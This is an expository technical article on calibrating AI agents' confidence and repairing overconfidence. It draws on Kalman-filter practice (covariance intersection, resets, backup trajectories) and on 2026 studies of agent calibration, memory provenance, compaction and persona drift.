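An operator who knows how an agent's confidence compares with its past results can correct its confidence estimates without changing the agent. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. Dividing by 2 is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 92% (odds of 11.5 to 1) becomes 77% (3.4 to 1).

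Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. In the coding experiment described earlier, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, but reviewers gave its finished patches an average 73% chance of being correct. To fix that, the operator would also have to shift the odds, for example by dividing them by five, which turns 73% into 35%. Neither correction changes the order of the estimates, so neither helps separate good patches from bad ones.

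Doing that requires more information, which *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) takes from the whole run. The method calculates 48 features from the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. Some features describe how those probabilities change from step to step or vary within a step. Others describe the first and last steps, or the length of the run. A logistic regression, trained on runs with known outcomes, turns the features into a probability of success. The table shows results for a version that automatically drops features that don't help.

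| Source of confidence | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam: ECE | Humanity's Last Exam: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities in the last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
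| Features of the whole run | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA (factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science), the new method improved both calibration and discrimination. On Humanity's Last Exam, its calibration error was very small, but its AUROC was only slightly better than that of the agents' stated confidence. Most of the improvement probably came from learning that the agents usually failed. Temperature scaling couldn't correct for this because it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it.

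The regression is simple enough to train on a few hundred runs. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks. But it needs token probabilities, which many developers don't release.

### Adaptive conformal inference

An agent gives some estimates as ranges, such as how long a set of tests will take. Conformal prediction builds a range from past errors. If 90% of past predictions were within four minutes of the actual time, a range of four minutes either side of a new prediction should contain the actual time in 90% of future cases. This works only if future tasks resemble past ones.

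Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range as results arrive. Let α be the desired miss rate, say 10%, and α_t the miss rate the method currently aims for when it sets the range. After each result,

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the result fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises α_t by 0.0005, which narrows it. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and α_t stays level only if 10% of results are misses.

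The method comes with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the data. If α_t falls below 0, the range becomes infinite and the next result can't miss it. If α_t rises above 1, the range becomes empty and the next result must miss it. So α_t can never go further than γ beyond 0 or 1, and hits and misses have to balance in the long run. After T results, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

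(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting value. With a start of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, that is 18 percentage points after 1,000 results and 1.8 points after 10,000. A step size of 0.02 lowers the limit to 4.6 points after 1,000 results, but the width of the range then fluctuates more.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A method that gave an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), provides limits for shorter periods, even when nobody knows how quickly the data are changing.

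Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would vary. They show four of 12 stocks, chosen because a fixed range had clearly failed for them. The adaptive range contained close to 90% of results in every two-year period, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

*Green SARC* (2026), which describes a system for limiting the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, reports a similar test. A bound set using short conversations covered 98.8% of results in long ones instead of the target 90%, so the system rejected work unnecessarily. The adaptive method brought coverage back to 90.0%.

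These methods suit quantities that an agent predicts often and can soon check. They are less useful for predicting whether a patch will work, because the result may take days to arrive and the "range" for a yes-or-no question is a set of answers. A set containing both "works" and "fails" always includes the correct answer but gives the operator no information.

Agents can also use adaptive calibration to decide when to stop reasoning. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates a small calibration module for each question as the model works on it. On a set of mathematics problems unlike those used in training, the method saved 67.0% of the computation, compared with 24.8% for a fixed calibrator, while the error rate stayed low.

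### Combining evidence that may overlap

Making a filter less certain treats the symptom if the filter is counting the same evidence twice. When engineers know how two estimates are correlated, they can include the correlation in the calculation. When they don't, they can use covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. It combines estimates x_a and x_b, with covariances P_a and P_b, as

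P⁻¹ = ωP_a⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_b⁻¹,

x = P(ωP_a⁻¹x_a + (1 − ω)P_b⁻¹x_b),

where the weight ω is between 0 and 1, and engineers usually choose it to make P as small as possible. The usual formula for independent estimates adds both inverses in full. Here the weights add up to 1, so a repeated estimate adds nothing. When the first drone in the earlier example gets its own estimate back from the second, its variance stays at 4 instead of falling to 2.

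Covariance intersection can still improve on its inputs when each is more accurate in a different direction. Suppose one drone knows a boat's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 16, and another drone has the opposite. With equal weights, the combined variance is 1.9 in both directions. The formula for independent estimates would give 0.94, so if the drones' errors really are independent, covariance intersection reports twice the necessary variance. But its result is never overconfident as long as neither input was, however strongly their errors are correlated.

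Overlap can be hard to see when a sensor runs its own filter, as many satellite receivers do. The sensor's successive outputs share errors, even if each is as accurate as the manufacturer states. Carpenter and D'Souza warn that feeding these outputs into a second filter as if they were independent makes divergence more likely. Engineers can add quantities to the second filter to represent the shared error, but they have to choose a size and duration for it.

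False certainty about heading needs a different repair because it comes from the filter's own approximations. If a mapping vehicle's filter keeps using its first line of sight to a beacon in those approximations, distance readings no longer reduce its calculated uncertainty about the heading.

This is the simplest kind of observability constraint, a rule that stops a filter from gaining information about something its sensors can't determine. But a poor first estimate makes every later approximation less accurate, so Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis developed a version that uses the most accurate approximations that still satisfy the constraint.

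### Recording where an agent's claims came from

An agent can avoid counting a source twice if its memory records where each claim came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes storing claims in a graph that links each one to its evidence. The links lead back to original sources, such as a user's message or a document. Two claims count as independent only if they share no original source, so five summaries of one web page count as one piece of evidence.

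This is stricter than covariance intersection, which can still gain some information from two partly overlapping estimates. It also depends on complete records. If two websites copied the same press release without citing it, they would appear independent in the graph.

He and Yu tested their rules on 24 hand-written cases, 19 of which contained a claim the agent shouldn't make without qualification. The full system let none of the 19 through and kept all five properly supported claims. Simply labelling each record with its source let 18 of the 19 through. The tests used structured data and no language model, so they don't show how well an agent would extract claims and sources from ordinary text.

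The links also help when evidence changes. *PACMI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a hotel is sold out on a date it had planned around. The system marks the outdated record as superseded and the records that depended on it as needing verification, but deletes none of them. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) found that recording the reasons for each stored verdict was nearly as safe as rechecking everything, with 37% fewer checks in the main test. This held only to the extent that the agent had recorded its reasons.

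Knowing where a claim came from is useful only if the source indicates whether the claim is true. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on agents that reread their own records, marking each record's source changed the results only when the marks were correlated with the truth. Adding verified records helped more, and when they were added mattered more than how many there were. The first few answers largely determined whether a store of records became mostly true or mostly false.

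*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that, on a set of long conversations, updating an agent's stored probabilities with Bayes' rule did no better than keeping the latest statement. Bayesian updating did much better on contradictory and outdated information once each observation came with an estimate of its reliability, based on how certain its wording was.

### Resetting a filter

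If a filter has already become overconfident, changing its settings may not help quickly enough. Carpenter and D'Souza advise including a way to reset the covariance without changing the estimate. This suits a filter whose estimate is still reasonable but which has begun to reject measurements because its covariance is too small. Operators may also want to keep the position and velocity while resetting the estimates of sensor biases.

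In the drifting-offset example with a gate, forcing the filter to accept a reading moved its estimate by only 0.12. If an operator first resets the variance to 100, the gate accepts the reading without being forced, and the estimate moves by 6.98. But the filter still models the offset as constant, so its estimate will fall behind again unless the operator also adds process noise.

A filter can also restart from a saved state. Carpenter and D'Souza suggest this if a computer reset has stopped the filter or if engineers can reliably tell when the divergence began. The system must save the full estimate and covariance regularly, and project the saved values forward to the present before restarting. After a restart, the filter depends heavily on its next few measurements, which is how Hitomi's trouble began.

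Their third recommendation is to keep a backup trajectory that the filter's measurements don't alter. The spacecraft calculates it from an earlier estimate and the equations of motion. If the filter's estimate moves too far from the backup, the software can raise an alarm or restart the filter from the backup. The spacecraft can also use the backup to point its antenna while the filter is off.

A backup can be much less accurate than the filter and still serve this purpose. One format that NASA missions have used is accurate only to within tens of kilometres. It also becomes less accurate over time, so on long missions operators have to replace it periodically with a current estimate from the filter. If the filter is already wrong then, the backup will contain the same error, and comparing the two won't reveal it.

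### Resetting an agent

An agent's operator can similarly roll back the agent's context and files to a point before the mistake, or start afresh by giving a new copy of the agent the original task without the old conversation. The closest equivalent to resetting only the covariance is to keep the agent's conclusion as a hypothesis, remove its stated confidence, and have the agent recheck the original evidence.

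Rolling back works only if the operator knows roughly when the error began and also restores the agent's notes. It can't undo actions outside the system, such as a payment. It also doesn't repair a faulty source of evidence, which may be one reason only 3% of detected cases recovered in the retrieval experiment described earlier.

Many coding agents already perform a partial reset called compaction, replacing a conversation with a summary when it grows too long for the context window. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction reverses persona drift, a change in how a model presents itself. For example, a model that says in a new chat that it has no preferences may name a favourite programming language after hours of coding.

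The study used 57 real sessions from users of two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Unrelated questions were put to copies of the conversation made at various points, and the copies were then discarded, so the questions couldn't affect the session. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 on how closely they matched an assistant's usual manner. Drift was the difference between this score and the score after meaningless text of the same length.

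After the 169 compactions in these sessions, drift changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers had set in advance for no meaningful effect. Average drift in these sessions was only 0.165 points, so the result rules out a full reset more clearly than a partial one. The size of the drift also depended on which model did the scoring, and some scorers found none on average.

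An exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. It reminded the model that it is an AI assistant and showed it the expected style. Reminders unrelated to persona affected the format of answers similarly, so the exchange probably works as a general prompt to follow instructions.

The study measured how models express themselves, not whether their beliefs about a task were correct, so its result on compaction doesn't show that false beliefs survive it. They still could, because the agent writes the summary itself and can copy a wrong conclusion into it.

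Removing a single false belief can work better than a full reset. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learn by writing notes in memory files. One had noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to build a tower and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, its towers became significantly taller. Erasing a useful technique from another agent's notes made that agent's towers shorter, so clearing the whole memory would also have done harm.

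### Training an agent on its results

Developers can also train an agent to state its confidence more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes a method that scores the agent's estimate at every step against the final result of the task. During training, the agent makes six attempts at each task. The reward for each step is based on 1 minus its Brier score, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability that the attempt will succeed.

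The main experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks described in text. It compared four versions of the reward, each with an extra term to keep the estimates from bunching together or collapsing to 0% or 100%.

| Measure | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 47.5% | 8% to 16% |
| ECE | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
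| AUROC over the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Success rate for the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |

Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always estimated a 5.7% chance of success would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents'. The rise in AUROC is much smaller, but it is better evidence that the agents learned something about individual cases.

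The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. Before training, it hardly distinguished between tasks at the first step, with an AUROC of 0.56. Afterwards, its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70. Its ability to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task did not improve significantly. This kind of confidence could help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person, but not whether to abandon one attempt and try again.

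In a second set of text-based games, training did improve the agent's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, though only in the first few steps. Each version of the experiment used a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Training can also make other measures of confidence less reliable. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did before training. After training, they predicted success worse than chance in two of the three environments, because the model now assigned the highest probabilities to its wording on steps that failed. An operator who used token probabilities to monitor the agent, as Zhang and colleagues do, would have to refit the calibrator.

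### Calibration after a change of agent

Operators often replace the model behind an agent, and a correction fitted to the old model may not suit the new one. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* tested this with a separate program that predicts whether a coding agent's run will succeed and stops the run early once the predicted probability of success or failure reaches 95%. The study used 4,989 runs by ten models on the same 500 programming tasks. It trained the program on runs from some models, then applied it to runs from models left out of training.

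Calibration mostly carried over when the same program judged two new models. Their calibration errors typically differed by about 2 percentage points for predictions of success and 4 points for predictions of failure. But the program overestimated GPT-5-mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11 points. Both errors remained when the study changed the training models, the tasks and the stopping threshold.

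An average over all ten models would have hidden these exceptions, so an operator should check the calibration of each new agent before relying on it. The study couldn't confirm either error on a second set of tasks, where the program made no confident predictions of success for GPT-5-mini. It also didn't test the agents' own statements of confidence, which might carry over better or worse.

A model can lose its calibration if an operator changes its settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models while varying how randomly they chose words and how precisely their weights were stored. Operators commonly reduce that precision to save memory. Calibration done under one setting could substantially overstate reliability under another, even when the questions came from the same source.

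### What added uncertainty costs

Adding uncertainty makes a filter less precise if its model was already right. If the offset stops drifting, the filter with a process noise of 0.1 still has a typical error of about 0.4, however many readings it receives. A filter without process noise that starts when the drift stops has a typical error of 0.1 after 100 readings. Underweighting also reduces precision if it stays on, which is why the Shuttle's rule switched it off below 1,000 m.

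A less certain filter is also more vulnerable to faulty readings. With a process noise of 0.1, a three-sigma gate accepts readings up to 3.5 away from the prediction. A faulty reading that is 3.4 too high would pass and move the estimate by 0.9. If the offset were constant and the filter had no process noise, then after 100 measurements the gate would reject the same reading. Even if the reading were accepted, it would move the estimate by only 0.03.

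Adding noise can also hide a wrong model. The filter with a process noise of 0.1 still treats the steady drift as random movement, yet its average NIS is 0.94, close to the ideal of 1. The fault becomes serious when the measurements stop. After 50 steps without a reading, the estimate is 5.3 behind the offset, but the filter reports a standard deviation of only 2.3. A filter that also estimated the rate of drift would have stayed close to the offset and been a better repair, but with the NIS so close to 1, the engineer had no reason to look for it.

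Correcting an agent's stated confidence in a patch from 92% to 35% after the agent has finished changes only the number the operator sees. The agent will still submit the patch unless something in the system acts on the new number.

Some agents use stored probabilities in their decisions. *Belief Memory* describes an agent that uses them to choose which memories to retrieve. When it had to choose without them, the agent could no longer judge between conflicting claims, and its success rate on household tasks fell from 59.9% to 51.8%.

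Otherwise the operator has to supply the rule, for example by having a person review every patch whose estimated chance of working is below 50%. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the corrected estimates would average 35% and would barely distinguish working patches from broken ones. The rule would probably send most patches to review, including most of those that worked.
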